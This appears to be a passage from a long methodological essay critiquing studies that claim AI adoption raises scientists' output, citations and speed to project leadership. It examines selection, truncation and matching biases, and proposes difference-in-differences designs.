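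Some readers may also cite an AI paper for its method rather than its findings. A biologist who publishes a program for counting cells can expect citations from people who use it. Ding and colleagues found the largest citation advantage for papers that adapt AI models to a scientific problem, ahead of those that apply existing models. Hao and colleagues' example of lasting influence is a 1988 paper on predicting diabetes with an algorithm called ADAP. That paper is also the usual reference for a public dataset on diabetes among Pima women, which students have long used to practice machine learning, so many of its citations probably credit the data. People who make useful methods and datasets deserve these citations, but a scientist who only uses an existing tool shouldn't expect the same benefit.

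AlphaFold again allows a stronger test. In *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, Yu compared structural biologists, who study the shapes of proteins, with other life scientists before and after AlphaFold2 became available. Subtracting the change among the other scientists removes trends that affected both groups. Structural biologists published no more papers than before, but citations to their new projects rose by 10%, far less than the 98.70%. The estimate covers the whole field, including people who never used AlphaFold2, so the gain for users may have been larger.

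Part of AlphaFold's benefit may come from its being a new and powerful method rather than from its use of AI. The Innovation Growth Lab (2025) compared its impact with that of other frontier developments in the field and found effects that were typically as large or larger. Papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were twice as likely to be cited in a clinical article, but the researchers themselves saw no increase.

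### What citations don't measure

A paper can receive many citations because it opens a new line of research or because it improves on an old one. The disruption score tries to tell these apart by looking at what later papers cite along with it:

$$D = \frac{n_i - n_j}{n_i + n_j + n_k}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, $n_j$ the number that cite both, and $n_k$ the number that cite only its references. If 30 later papers cite only the paper, 50 cite both and 20 cite only its references, the score is $(30-50)/100 = -0.2$. A score near 1 means that later researchers no longer cite the earlier work, and a score near −1 means that they treat the paper as an addition to it.

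AI papers have lower disruption scores than non-AI papers in every discipline, both on average and among the top 5%. Hao and colleagues take this to mean that AI papers mostly develop existing fields and seldom start new ones.

That may well be true, but the score has weaknesses. As *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (2026) points out, recent papers look less disruptive unless researchers count citations over a fixed period. AI papers are mostly recent, and Hao and colleagues don't mention using a fixed period. A paper's score also rises when later authors cite it and skip its sources, even if they do so for convenience and the paper added little. Tan and colleagues found that papers from leading AI institutions more often replace the AI research they cite in this way.

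More citations don't make a paper more reliable either. *When AI Meets Science* found that papers with AI methods attract more citations than other papers and that journals retract them more often, except in some of the physical sciences and engineering. It calls the citation advantage "unwarranted", which goes further than its evidence because the analysis adjusts only for publication type, period and language, and doesn't measure the quality of the papers. Journals may retract more of the AI papers because they contain more errors or fraud, or because papers with more readers get more scrutiny.

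AI may raise citations without changing the research. *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026) looked for signs of AI-assisted writing in 29 journals from the PLoS and Nature groups. After adjusting for journal, discipline and the authors' records, it found that a 0.1 increase in its score for AI use was associated with 7.9% more citations in the first year. Clearer writing could explain this, or ambitious authors may be more likely to try new tools early.

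## Leading a project 1.37 years earlier

Hao and colleagues found that scientists who adopt AI take an average of 7.33 years to become project leaders, compared with 8.70 years for non-adopters, a difference of 1.37 years. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise* describes this as nearly 1.5 years and calls AI a "career accelerator" for individual scientists.

The study counts the years from a scientist's first paper to their first as the last-named author. It classes scientists as "junior" until that paper and "established" from then on. The sample of 2,282,029 people excludes anyone whose papers all appeared within a single year and anyone who was the last author on their first paper.

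The publication data contain no ages, although the article says that adopters become established "at earlier ages". If two chemists both lead their first project at 35, but one published a first paper at 22 and the other at 27, the first waited 13 years after that paper and the second waited 8.

### What last authorship measures

In most natural sciences, the person who did most of the work is listed first among a paper's authors and the head of the laboratory is listed last. Author order would not reliably identify these roles if many teams listed their authors alphabetically. According to the supplement to Hao and colleagues' study, 16.89% of the papers have authors in alphabetical order. But short lists often end up that way by chance, half the time with two names and one time in six with three. The researchers shuffled each paper's author list ten times and found that 15.31% of the shuffled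 lists were alphabetical. They estimate from the difference that 1.58% of teams choose alphabetical order on purpose. The estimate is highest in physics, at 1.89%.

This makes alphabetical order a minor problem, but the test can't detect other customs. Some teams list authors by how much they contributed, so the last author did the least. On a paper by two students, the last author may not have led the project.

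A second check used statements in which authors report who did what. Junior scientists mostly ran experiments and analyzed data. The share of their work that was conceptual, such as developing ideas and writing, rose during the junior years and leveled off at 60% or more around the time they first appeared as last author. This is good evidence that last authorship usually marks a change in a scientist's role. The researchers don't report whether the change is the same for adopters as for everyone else.

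Even so, a scientist's first last-authorship may not coincide with getting a job, a grant or tenure. A postdoctoral researcher who supervises a student's side project can be last author without having a laboratory, and a new professor with a large grant may wait years for the group's first paper. The wait also depends on the kind of research. If two scientists open laboratories on the same day, the one who analyzes existing brain scans may publish within a year, while the one who has to breed mice may need three. The first would appear to have become a leader two years earlier. AI is more common in research that starts from existing data, so some of the 1.37 years could come from differences in how long projects take.

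### How the study calculates the wait

The two averages come from curves that Hao and colleagues fitted to the observed waits. Each curve gives the share of scientists $S(t)$ who are still waiting $t$ years after their first paper:

$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}, \qquad \bar t = E[t \mid t>1] = \frac{1}{\lambda} + 1$$

The average wait to become a leader is $\bar t = 1/\lambda + 1$ years, where $\lambda$ is the rate at which waiting scientists become leaders. The one year is added because the average covers only waits of more than a year. For adopters $\lambda$ is 0.158, which gives $1/0.158 + 1 = 7.33$ years. For non-adopters it is 0.130, which gives 8.70 years, apart from a small rounding difference. At these rates, about 15% of the adopters still waiting become leaders each year, compared with 12% of the non-adopters.

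A few very long waits pull up both averages. According to the same curves, half of the adopters have become project leaders after 5.4 years and half of the non-adopters after 6.3 years, so the medians differ by only about 11 months.

The model assumes that a scientist's chance of becoming a leader is the same every year. It is hard to believe that a doctoral student in their second year has the same chance as a researcher in their tenth. The curves fit the data closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.995 for adopters and 0.987 for the rest, where 1 is a perfect fit, but this is weak evidence for the assumption. The share of scientists who have not yet become leaders can only fall over time, and a smooth falling curve usually fits such data well even when its assumptions are wrong.

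Hao and colleagues derive the curve from a birth–death model, in which people enter and leave a population at random and $\lambda$ is the exit rate minus the entry rate. The same formula describes a single-counter queue, where each new arrival lengthens the wait for others. Scientific careers may be partly like that, but the derivation doesn't affect the result, because the researchers estimated $\lambda$ directly from the observed waits.

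### The chance of ever leading a project

The average wait covers only people who became leaders, since the study models those who left science separately. Most people in both groups never led a project. Among adopters, 45% became leaders. The article reports that this rate is 13.64% higher than the rate for non-adopters, so about 40% of non-adopters became leaders.

The statistical evidence for this difference is weak. The article reports p-values below 0.2 in four of the six disciplines, while researchers usually require a value below 0.05. Even if AI adoption made no difference, about one discipline in five would have a p-value below 0.2 by chance.

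The test is also odd because it compares 46 yearly values for adopters with 46 for non-adopters, presumably one for each year from 1980 to 2025. A year in the early 1980s with few adopters therefore counts as much as a later year with thousands. The p-values are high because the difference varied a lot from year to year, not because the study had too few scientists.

The average wait to lead a project is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of scientists ever lead one, because some leave science while they are waiting. In a hypothetical example, 6% of the junior scientists in each of two groups become leaders each year, while 6% leave science each year in the first group and 10% in the second. If these rates stay constant, those who become leaders do so after an average of 8.3 years in the first group and 6.3 years in the second. The second group's average is two years shorter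 only because more of its slower members leave before leading a project. In that group, 38% of members ever lead one, compared with 50% in the first.

Adopters did better on both measures, so more frequent departures alone can't explain their shorter wait. But if the rates of becoming a leader and of leaving were constant, people who leave would wait as long on average as people who become leaders, so a group that leads sooner should also leave sooner. Hao and colleagues found that adopters lead sooner but leave at about the same time as non-adopters, or slightly later. The constant rates are therefore an approximation at best.

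### Who is in the sample

According to the methods section, the researchers treated people with no papers after 2022 as having left science. They excluded everyone who was still publishing, because the final status of those careers was unclear. That makes sense for people who were still junior, but if a biologist first led a project in 2005 and was still publishing in 2024, we already know how long it took them to become a leader. The methods section lists no exception for such people, though the released code may contain one.

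If the 1.37-year figure covers only people who had stopped publishing by the end of 2022, it leaves out nearly all of today's active scientists, including the most successful. In that case, we also can't learn anything about chatbots from it, since ChatGPT came out only weeks before the cutoff. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that the generative AI era is still too short for a separate analysis of careers.

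The size of the sample depends heavily on the cutoff. Moving it one year later, to the end of 2023, adds about 577,000 people, a quarter of the original sample. Moving it one year earlier removes about 335,000. With either cutoff, adopters were more likely to become leaders and did so sooner. Some of the people counted as having left had probably only paused. The data end in March 2025, so someone can be counted after only 27 months without a paper. Among scientists who stopped publishing and later returned, 23% of the breaks lasted more than three years.

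Another problem is that some of the scientists counted as beginners were already experienced. The data start in 1980, so a physicist who had been publishing since 1965 could appear as a newcomer in 1980 and as a leader a year later. Since few scientists used AI then, this probably shortens the average wait of non-adopters more than that of adopters. The adopters' wait could also be shortened if the researchers counted only papers in the six disciplines. An established computer scientist who moved into medical imaging would then appear as a junior scientist and might become a "leader" almost immediately.

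### Later starters have shorter recorded waits

The end of the data creates a bias in favor of adopters by excluding long waits, a problem called truncation. Under the rule in the methods section, anyone in the sample who published a first paper in 2015 had stopped publishing by the end of 2022. Their wait to become a leader can't have been longer than seven years, which is less than the average for either group. People who started then and needed ten years are missing. Even if the code kept leaders who were still publishing, it would leave out people who hadn't yet become leaders when the data ended.

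Two imaginary entry cohorts, meaning groups of scientists who started in the same period, show how large the effect can be. In both, the true average wait is 10 years, and the chance of becoming a leader is the same every year. If we can observe a cohort for $T$ years, the average of the waits that end in that time is

$$E[t \mid t<T] = \frac{1}{\lambda} - \frac{T}{e^{\lambda T}-1}$$

| Cohort | True average wait | Share who become leaders while observed | Average completed wait |
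|---|---|---|---|
| Observed for 30 years | 10 years | 95% | 8.4 years |
| Observed for 15 years | 10 years | 78% | 5.7 years |

The later cohort seems to become leaders 2.7 years sooner, although nothing about its careers is different. That is twice the gap in the study. If three-quarters of the adopters' completed waits came from the later cohort, but only a quarter of the non-adopters' did, the adopters would appear to be 1.37 years faster. (I chose round numbers, and the exact match is a coincidence.)

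Adopters probably started later on average, because the share of researchers using AI grew about 135-fold in geology and 362-fold in physics between 1980 and 2025. But science as a whole also grew, so many non-adopters are recent too. The article doesn't give the two groups' starting years, and its methods don't describe any adjustment for them, so truncation could account for a little of the gap or for all of it.

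Comparing adopters and non-adopters who started in the same year would address this problem. It would also help to include people who have not yet become leaders and count the years they have waited so far. Out of 100 people in the later cohort, about 78 become leaders within 15 years and 22 are still waiting. All 100 together have waited about 777 years. Dividing 777 by 78 gives about 10 years, the true average. This calculation assumes that the yearly chance of becoming a leader is constant, but standard methods for survival data can do the same without that assumption.

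### AI papers written after the wait was over

One AI-augmented paper at any time makes a scientist an adopter, so the article's "AI-adopting junior scientists" may not all have used AI before they became leaders. If a scientist became a leader in 1998 and published their first AI paper in 2015, their wait still counts toward the adopters' average, even though AI can't have shortened it.

The rule is also more likely to count people with long careers as adopters, so it may shift the average wait in the opposite direction from truncation. For example, suppose two equally large groups of scientists publish one paper a year and continue for ten years after becoming leaders. If one group waits 5 years to lead and the other waits 15, their members write 15 and 25 papers each. If each paper has a 1% chance of an AI label, 14% of the fast group and 22% of the slow group become adopters. Adopters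 then have an average wait of 11.1 years and non-adopters 9.7 years. AI has no effect in this example, but it appears to delay leadership by 1.4 years.

The same rule raises adopters' apparent chance of becoming leaders. Suppose that half of all newcomers leave after two papers without leading a project, and the other half write 20 papers and become leaders. If each paper has the same 1% chance of using AI, 90% of adopters would be leaders, compared with 45% of non-adopters. In the study, adopters were only 14% more likely to become leaders, so the rule could easily produce the whole difference.

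As with output, both effects are weaker if a small group of specialists writes most of the AI papers. The published figures don't show how far the two biases in the wait cancel out, so the true difference could be smaller or larger than 1.37 years.

A better test would take everyone who was still junior three years after their first paper, divide them by whether they had published an AI paper by then, and follow both groups. Later AI papers would then not affect who counts as an adopter. Hao and colleagues matched scientists on their early careers to compare output and citations, but they report no such comparison for leadership. The estimated gap has also fallen, from about four years in the first preprint to 1.37 years.

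### Smaller teams and fewer places for newcomers

AI papers have fewer authors than other papers, and most of the difference is in the number of junior scientists:

| Authors per paper | AI papers | Other papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 1.99 | 2.89 | −31% |
| Established | 3.58 | 4.01 | −11% |
| All | 5.57 | 6.90 | −19% |

Small teams make it easier to become a leader by the study's definition, because every paper has one last author. If the order of names were random, each author on an AI paper would have about an 18% chance of being last, compared with about 14% on a non-AI paper. Six people who write one paper together produce one last author, but if they split into two teams of three and each team writes a paper, they produce two without anyone being promoted.

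This can explain only part of the gap, because most of the adopters' papers are probably not AI papers. If a quarter were AI papers and names were listed in random order, an adopter would be about 6% more likely than a non-adopter to be listed last on a given paper.

The number of papers could matter much more. If adopters had published three times as many papers a year from the start, and each paper had given them the same chance of being last author, they would have become leaders in about a third of the time. Their wait is only 16% shorter. Either they weren't publishing three times as much early in their careers, or last authorship depends much more on seniority than on the number of papers. Both are plausible. If the first is true, much of the gap in output opens later.

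Hao and colleagues also report that established scientists on AI papers are 10.77% younger than those on other papers, measured in years since first publication. They take this as further evidence that AI speeds up careers. But younger scientists may simply be more willing to try new methods. The paper also gives exactly the same figure for the reduction in the number of established scientists per team, so it may be a copying error.

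How smaller teams affect newcomers depends on why the teams are smaller. Junior scientists do much of the data analysis, and AI can take over some of it. If laboratories respond by hiring fewer beginners, AI could help those who are hired while keeping others out. But AI teams may also be smaller because they reuse existing data, or because the same workforce now writes more papers. Even if the workforce stayed the same size, there would be fewer places for beginners, because junior scientists make up 36% of authors on AI papers and 42% on other papers.

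Having fewer places for newcomers could also raise the share who succeed without improving anyone's prospects. If a field takes on ten newcomers and four become leaders, its success rate is 40%. If it turns away one of the six who wouldn't have become leaders, the rate rises to 44%, almost the adopters' 45%. This effect can't be detected in the study's data, which include people only once they have published a first paper.

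### Who leaves science

The article also reports that adopters are less likely to leave science. This is probably the same result as their higher rate of becoming leaders, because junior scientists in the sample either become leaders or stop publishing first. If 45% of adopters and 40% of non-adopters become leaders, then 55% and 60% leave as junior scientists.

In the supplement to Hao and colleagues' paper, scientists in Africa and South America were more likely to leave than those in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific region. Adopters were less likely to leave than non-adopters in North America and the Asia-Pacific region, but the difference was much smaller in Africa and South America. That difference was similar across types of employer, such as universities, companies and government agencies.

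The researchers also inferred gender and ethnicity from names. Women were more likely to leave than men, and adopting AI was associated with a smaller reduction in the likelihood of leaving for women than for men. Scientists classified as Black or Hispanic were more likely to leave than those classified as White or as Asian or Pacific Islander. The reduction among adopters was much smaller for Black scientists than for White and Asian or Pacific Islander scientists.

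Hao and colleagues call these findings preliminary. The gender analysis covers only 502,336 people, or 22% of the sample, compared with 63% for ethnicity and 94% for region. Names are also an unreliable guide, because many are common among both men and women, and categories designed for the United States fit scientists worldwide poorly. Random mistakes of this kind blur the differences between groups, so the real differences may be larger.

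"Leaving" also has a broad meaning here. The study includes only English-language papers, so a Brazilian ecologist who starts publishing only in Portuguese appears to have left science. So does a chemist who takes a job at a company that keeps its research secret. Such moves may be more common in some regions than in others.

If AI helps people stay in science, scientists with good computers, data and collaborators probably benefit most, which would fit the regional pattern. But the pattern would look much the same if AI had no effect and adopters in richer regions worked in better-funded laboratories. Comparing adopters with non-adopters at the same institutions would help separate the two explanations.

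## The comparison of scientists with similar early careers

Scientists who were already heading for success may be more likely to take up AI, a possibility Hao and colleagues raise in their supplement. They tested it directly only once, by comparing adopters with non-adopters whose early careers were similar.

The researchers compared 11,019 scientists who began using AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who never published an AI-augmented paper but had received similar numbers of citations a year over their first three years. The two groups began to diverge in the third year, and by the tenth the adopters received 24.45% more citations a year. When the researchers matched scientists on early output instead of early citations, adopters published 9.61% more papers in year ten.

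| Adopters' lead | Everyone in the main comparison | Similar early careers, in year ten |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per year | 384% | 24.45% |
| Papers per year | 202% | 9.61% |

For someone who would otherwise publish two papers a year, a 9.61% increase means about one extra paper every five years, while a 202% increase means four extra papers every year. The abstract gives the large figures. The main text says only that "the enhanced productivity and impact still hold" in the matched comparison, and only the supplement shows how much smaller the gaps became.

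### How much of the gap remains

The two columns measure slightly different things. The first covers 5.4 million people at every career stage, while the second covers people who took up AI very early in their careers and measures a single year, seven years later. AI may do more for the head of a large laboratory with twenty years of unanalyzed scans than for a doctoral student, and its benefits may keep growing after year ten.

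Hao and colleagues don't report how large a lead in output the 11,019 had over all non-adopters in year ten, before matching, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from matching. If that lead was 200%, matching removed nearly all of it. If it was 20%, matching removed only about half, and the rest of the drop comes from looking at early adopters.

Even so, it is hard to get from the second column back to the first. If the output gap started from zero in year three and kept growing at the same rate as it did up to year ten, it would reach a factor of 3.02 after

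$$7 \times \frac{\ln 3.02}{\ln 1.0961} \approx 84$$

years. Citations would need about 50 years to reach a factor of 4.84. If AI causes most of the headline gaps, it must therefore help other adopters many times more than it helps those who start early. The study has no evidence of that, and scientists who adopted AI in year five showed the same pattern as those who adopted it in year three. The labelling rule, which favors prolific scientists, and ordinary differences between the groups are easier explanations.

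According to Physics World, physicists who use AI receive an average of 183 citations a year, and other physicists receive 51. If the 24.45% increase in the matched comparison applied to physicists in general, AI would raise 51 citations to about 63, which accounts for about 12 of the 132 extra citations.

The matched comparison is stronger evidence that AI doesn't cause most of the headline gaps than that it causes what remains after matching, because much smaller biases are enough to produce a gap of 10% or 24%.

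### What the match leaves out

Matching on the early record removes any head start that had already shown up in that record. It doesn't remove advantages that take longer to show, and these need not be large. If adopters' output grew faster than non-adopters' by a rate $d$ each year, the whole gap in papers would appear within seven years when

$$(1+d)^7 = 1.0961, \qquad d \approx 1.3\%$$

For citations, a difference of 3.2% a year is enough.

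A scientist's field could easily make such a difference. Hao and colleagues mention matching scientists only on early citations or output, not on field or starting year. A medical imaging researcher who started in 2012 could be matched with a geologist who started in 1986, and anything that made imaging careers grow faster would then look like an effect of AI. Xu told Brown that when he asks lecture audiences whether AlphaFold would help with their research, few people raise their hands. A tool's usefulness depends heavily on what someone studies, so adopters and non-adopters probably work on different problems even if their first three years look alike.

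Laboratories matter for the same reason. Two doctoral students may each have two papers by year three, but the one in a rich laboratory has better prospects. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists about AI programs that write and run analysis code, and found that researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use them. Anthropic sells such a program, and the survey didn't cover natural scientists, but a similar link between prestige and adoption seems likely among them.

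Hao and colleagues had data that could have reduced this problem. OpenAlex lists authors' institutions, and they had collected 31.1 million acknowledgments of funding from 32,437 agencies to check whether funders favored topics where AI is common. They don't mention using either the institutions or the funding data to match scientists.

Quantitative skill and ambition are harder to account for, because no publication database records them. A student who programs well can train a neural network and can also analyze ordinary data faster than a colleague who doesn't program. Evans told Brown that individual scientists "have to deal with survival", by which he meant grants and promotions. If AI looks like a way to get ahead, the most ambitious scientists will probably adopt it first.

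Three years is also a short time to judge anyone by. One slow reviewer can move a paper from year three to year four. Imagine that adopters tend to come from stronger laboratories, and that their long-run average, $\mu_A$, is 2 papers a year, compared with $\mu_N = 1$ for non-adopters. If a share $r$ of the variation in early records reflects lasting differences and the rest is luck, then matching people with equal early records still leaves an expected gap of

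$$(1-r)(\mu_A-\mu_N)$$

With $r = 0.8$, an adopter and a non-adopter who both started at 1.5 papers a year can expect to publish 1.6 and 1.4 papers a year, respectively. The adopter ends up 0.2 papers a year (14%) ahead without any help from AI, because the adopter was probably a little unlucky early on and the non-adopter a little lucky.

A gap of this kind would open as soon as the matching period ended. Data on the 9,837 scientists who adopted AI in year five could reveal it, depending on how long the matching period was. It is five years in the supplement's text but three in a figure caption. If the caption is right, the groups were not matched on year four, which was before these scientists adopted AI, so a gap by then would point to selection.

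### Choosing people who never adopted AI

The comparison counts scientists as adopters if they published an AI paper in year three of their careers, and as non-adopters only if they published none in their whole recorded careers. It therefore leaves out someone with a promising start who publishes a first AI paper in year 15.

Because of the size bias, limiting the comparison group to people who never adopt AI tends to remove the most prolific scientists from it. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 scientists, all have identical first three years and no AI papers so far. Over the next twenty years, half of them publish 2 papers a year and half publish 4, and each paper has a 1% chance of being labeled as AI.

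| Papers a year | Scientists | Papers in 20 years | Chance of never adopting AI | Expected never-adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 40 | 66.9% | 334 |
| 4 | 500 | 80 | 44.8% | 224 |

The never-adopters average 2.8 papers a year, and the full group averages 3. If AI made no difference, scientists with the same start who adopted it in year three would also average 3, so they would appear 7% more productive than the never-adopters, which is most of the 9.61%. In a field where 5% of papers use AI, the same calculation gives a false lead of 35%. As before, the bias is weaker if a few specialists write most of the AI papers.

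The rule also keeps people who leave science early among the non-adopters, because a scientist who stops publishing in year four can no longer become an adopter. Hao and colleagues don't say whether they counted these people as publishing zero papers in year ten or left them out of the average. If they counted zeros, and 66% of adopters but only 60% of non-adopters were still publishing, adopters would have a 10% lead even if active scientists in both groups published equally. Staying in science is a real benefit if AI causes it, but few readers would understand it as higher productivity. If they left these people out, AI could look less useful than it is, because any less productive scientists it kept in the field would lower the adopters' average.

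### The first AI paper as a starting point

Hao and colleagues date a scientist's use of AI from the first AI-augmented paper. A paper published in year three may report work from year one or two, so the early record used for matching may already include some of AI's effect. The later record may contain little AI, since one AI paper is enough to make someone an adopter. Both problems would make the measured effect too small, as would counting scientists who never used AI as adopters. If a fifth of these adopters never used it, a true advantage of 12% would appear as 9.6%.

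Using a publication as the starting date can also exaggerate the effect, as critics of a different study have argued in print. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), Kusumegi and colleagues dated adoption from the first month in which a detector flagged one of a scientist's preprints as written with a language model. In *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026), Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet argued that this rule produces an apparent gain in output even if language models have no effect.

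The reason is that a busy month is more likely to contain a flagged paper. If a scientist publishes $m$ papers in an average month, at random times, and each has a small probability $p$ of being flagged, the expected numbers are

$$\text{before adoption: } m(1-p), \qquad \text{in the month of adoption: about } m+1$$

Adoption is dated to a scientist's first flagged paper, so the month of adoption contains at least one flagged paper and the months before it contain none. This makes publishing appear to speed up in the month of adoption.

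The original team replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026). They defended the association between language model use and output, and said the criticism applies to only one of their findings. They added that they had warned in their original paper against interpreting the size of the effect as causal.

In the *Nature* study, the slowdown before adoption would be tiny, because the classifier labels fewer than 1% of papers as AI. The extra paper in the year of adoption matters more. Matching on early output can correct for it fairly well if the researchers matched individuals year by year. Two people who each published three papers in year three had the same number of chances to become adopters that year.

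Matching on early citations doesn't have this advantage. Among scientists with the same early citations, those who published more papers in year three were more likely to become adopters, which brings back the size bias. If output within such a group has a standard deviation of half the mean, adopters will publish about $1+0.5^2 = 1.25$ times as much as the group's average. If all papers were equally cited, adopters would end up with about 25% more citations, almost exactly what the study found. The real bias is probably smaller, because scientists who needed more papers to get the same early citations tend to write papers that are cited less.

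### Why only 1,926 non-adopters?

The comparison group is smaller than the group of adopters, which is odd because non-adopters far outnumber adopters. The 310,957 AI-augmented papers have 5.57 authors on average, or about 1.7 million names counting repeats. So at most 1.7 million of the 5.4 million scientists can be adopters, and at least 3.6 million never used AI by the study's definition. Many of them had short careers, but it should still have been easy to find a different counterpart for each of the 11,019 adopters.

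The researchers may have reused non-adopters, matching each to nearly six adopters on average. This is a legitimate method, but it can make the result depend on very few people. If 100 of the 1,926 non-adopters were matched to half the adopters, the comparison group would provide only as much information as about 380 people used once each.

The researchers may instead have matched the averages of two groups without pairing individuals, which is riskier. A group in which everyone has 6 early papers has the same average as one in which half have 2 and half have 10, but the second group probably contains more future heads of large laboratories.

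With groups this small, chance is also a possible explanation again. The supplement gives a figure of 1,926 for the match on citations but none for the match on output. If the output match was about as large, and the standard deviation of annual output was 1.4 times the mean, the 99% margin of error around the 9.61% would be about ten percentage points either way. If the match provided only as much information as 380 people would, the margin would be about twenty points. Hao and colleagues plot 99% confidence bands but don't explain whether these allow for repeated use of the same people.

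The supplement doesn't describe how the scientists were matched or include a balance table, which would show how similar the groups were after matching. Researchers normally provide both. The Innovation Growth Lab's report on AlphaFold used coarsened exact matching, in which researchers divide each characteristic into bands and compare only cases that fall into the same bands on all of them. The report's appendices cover the method and the resulting groups.

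### What the researchers and others concluded

Hao and colleagues conclude from the match that, after accounting for potential selection, "AI itself contributes to the observed advantages". Later in the article they concede that they "cannot fully identify the causal linkage" between adopting AI and scientific impact. Both statements can be true if the first means only that AI has some effect. But in the discussion they also make a much stronger claim, that "AI adoption helps individual scientists publish 3.02 times more papers". This attributes the whole original gap to AI, and that gap is about twenty times the one that remained after matching. The researchers report no matched test for project leadership, so there is even less support for reading the 1.37 years as an effect of AI.

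Evans has described the advantage as real. "It's been great for them", he told National Public Radio (Riddle, 2026, *AI is helping individual scientists, study suggests — but not science*). But he also told Brown that if everybody used AI in the same way, the returns would diminish, because scientists would be competing over ever smaller performance advantages.

Even if AI causes the whole citation gap between matched scientists, the gap is harder to interpret because some of it may come from non-adopters losing citations. Readers have limited time, and a scientist who cites an AI paper may leave out another paper. If AI raised adopters' citations by 12% and lowered non-adopters' citations by 10% by drawing attention away from their work, adopters would be 24% ahead. Someone deciding whether to use AI might still care about the full 24%, but a university could not expect all its scientists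 to gain that much.

Outside scientists mostly accepted that AI had helped its users but worried about its effect on science as a whole. In *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science* (Zhao, 2026), a news story in *Science*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri of Yale University called AI "a tool that benefits individuals but destroys science". Yian Yin, a computational social scientist at Cornell University, praised the scale of the analysis and said such patterns are extremely hard to quantify. Zhao also quotes Dashun Wang of Northwestern University and Zhicheng Lin of Yonsei University, but quotes none of the four on whether successful scientists might be more likely to adopt AI.

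In *AI won’t fix a broken system*, the neuroscientist Tim Requarth (2026) is skeptical that AI benefits science but accepts that it benefits careers. He writes that AI tools "turbocharge individual scientists" and blames a system that rewards paper counts over progress. His argument could work just as well without the claim that AI causes the career benefits. If the system rewards people who produce many papers on safe topics, and those people are also more likely to take up AI, adopters would be ahead even if AI did nothing for them.

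*Claims about AI and science* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, was more careful. It advised readers to treat the figures as "quite context-specific numbers rather than as absolutes", but it didn't discuss selection either.

### A stronger design with the same data

The same publication records would support a better test. It would compare scientists who adopted AI with others in the same field who started in the same year and adopted it later. Both groups eventually chose to use AI, so they are more likely to have similar skills and ambitions, and to work on problems where AI is useful. The test would then compare how much each group's output changed:

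$$\text{effect} = (E_{\text{after}} - E_{\text{before}}) - (L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}})$$

$E$ is the average output of the earlier adopters and $L$ is the average output of the later adopters, each measured before and after the earlier group adopted AI. Both periods must end before the later group adopts it.

One example compares two groups of radiologists who published their first papers in 2008. One group first used AI in 2015 and the other in 2020. Between 2011 and 2014, the earlier adopters published 2.0 papers a year and the later adopters 1.8. Between 2016 and 2019, they published 2.9 and 2.4. The estimated effect is the earlier adopters' increase of 0.9 minus the later adopters' increase of 0.6, or 0.3 papers a year. Comparing only the second period would give 0.5. Leaving out 2015 removes the extra paper that marks the start of AI use.

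The calculation assumes that without AI, both groups' output would have risen by the same amount. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can show each group's output for every year before adoption. If the earlier adopters' output was already rising faster in 2012 and 2013, the assumption is probably wrong. It is much more believable if the two groups' output followed parallel trends for several years and diverged only after 2015.

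Using later adopters as the comparison group would make AI look less helpful than it is, because a radiologist who first used AI in 2020 must still have been publishing then, while some of the 2015 group may have left science by 2018. A second comparison could avoid this by including everyone in the field who started in 2008 and had no AI paper by the end of 2015, whether they soon left science or later adopted AI. This group would be less similar to the adopters in other ways, but if both comparisons gave roughly the same answer, neither problem could be very serious.

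In both comparisons, the researchers should keep following people after they stop publishing and count those years as zero. They could then report separately how many people stayed and how much the remaining scientists published. Following scientists who were still junior at the end of 2015 in the same way would provide the missing test for leadership.

Researchers could test the procedure on a technique other than AI. Flow cytometry, which uses lasers to count and sort cells, would be a good choice because its users also cluster in certain fields and laboratories. If biologists whose first flow cytometry paper appeared in year three were also about 10% more productive by year ten than those who never used it, the matched gap would be weak evidence of an effect specific to AI. Hao and colleagues made a similar comparison with nanotechnology, but only for citations to papers, not careers.

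Even the better comparison doesn't show why a scientist adopted AI in 2015 and not in 2020. A radiologist who wins a large grant may hire a data specialist and two postdoctoral researchers in the same year. The grant would then lead to both an AI paper and a rise in output, though the radiologist's earlier record might look identical to those of scientists who didn't adopt AI. Separating the effect of AI from that of the grant requires data on funding and staff, or an outside event that gives some scientists access to AI without changing their budgets.

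## Studies that follow scientists before and after they adopt language models

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 came close to being such an outside event. Scientists in most countries gained access to the same tool at almost the same time, and the basic version was free. They still chose whether to use it, so selection remains a problem, but nobody's output before that date can owe anything to ChatGPT. Several teams have since applied the calculation from the radiologist example, which economists call difference-in-differences, to scientists who took up language models. It needs only four numbers:

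| Papers per year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Non-adopters | 2.0 | 2.5 |

A comparison that uses only the right-hand column finds that adopters publish 2.4 times as much. Difference-in-differences assumes instead that the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI, which can mean two things. If both groups would have gained the same number of papers, adopters would have reached 4.5, and AI added 1.5 papers, or 33%. If both would have grown by the same percentage, adopters would have reached 5.0, and AI added one paper, or 20%:

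$$\frac{6.0/4.0}{2.5/2.0} = 1.20$$

Both published studies described below use the percentage version. The two versions agree when the groups start at the same level, which is a good reason to match adopters with non-adopters who had similar output.

### Preprints after ChatGPT

The best-known study of this kind is *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, published in *Science* in December 2025. Kusumegi and colleagues collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that authors post online before peer review. The preprints dated from January 2018 to June 2024 and came from the servers arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities).

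The researchers couldn't observe who used a language model, so they inferred it from the abstracts. They took abstracts from before 2023, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and compared how often each word appeared in the human and the machine versions. For any new abstract, a detector then estimates $\alpha$, the share of the text that a language model wrote. In the reconstruction by Renault and colleagues, it picks the value of $\alpha$ that maximizes

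$$L(\alpha) = \prod_s \big[(1-\alpha)\,h_s + \alpha\, m_s\big]$$

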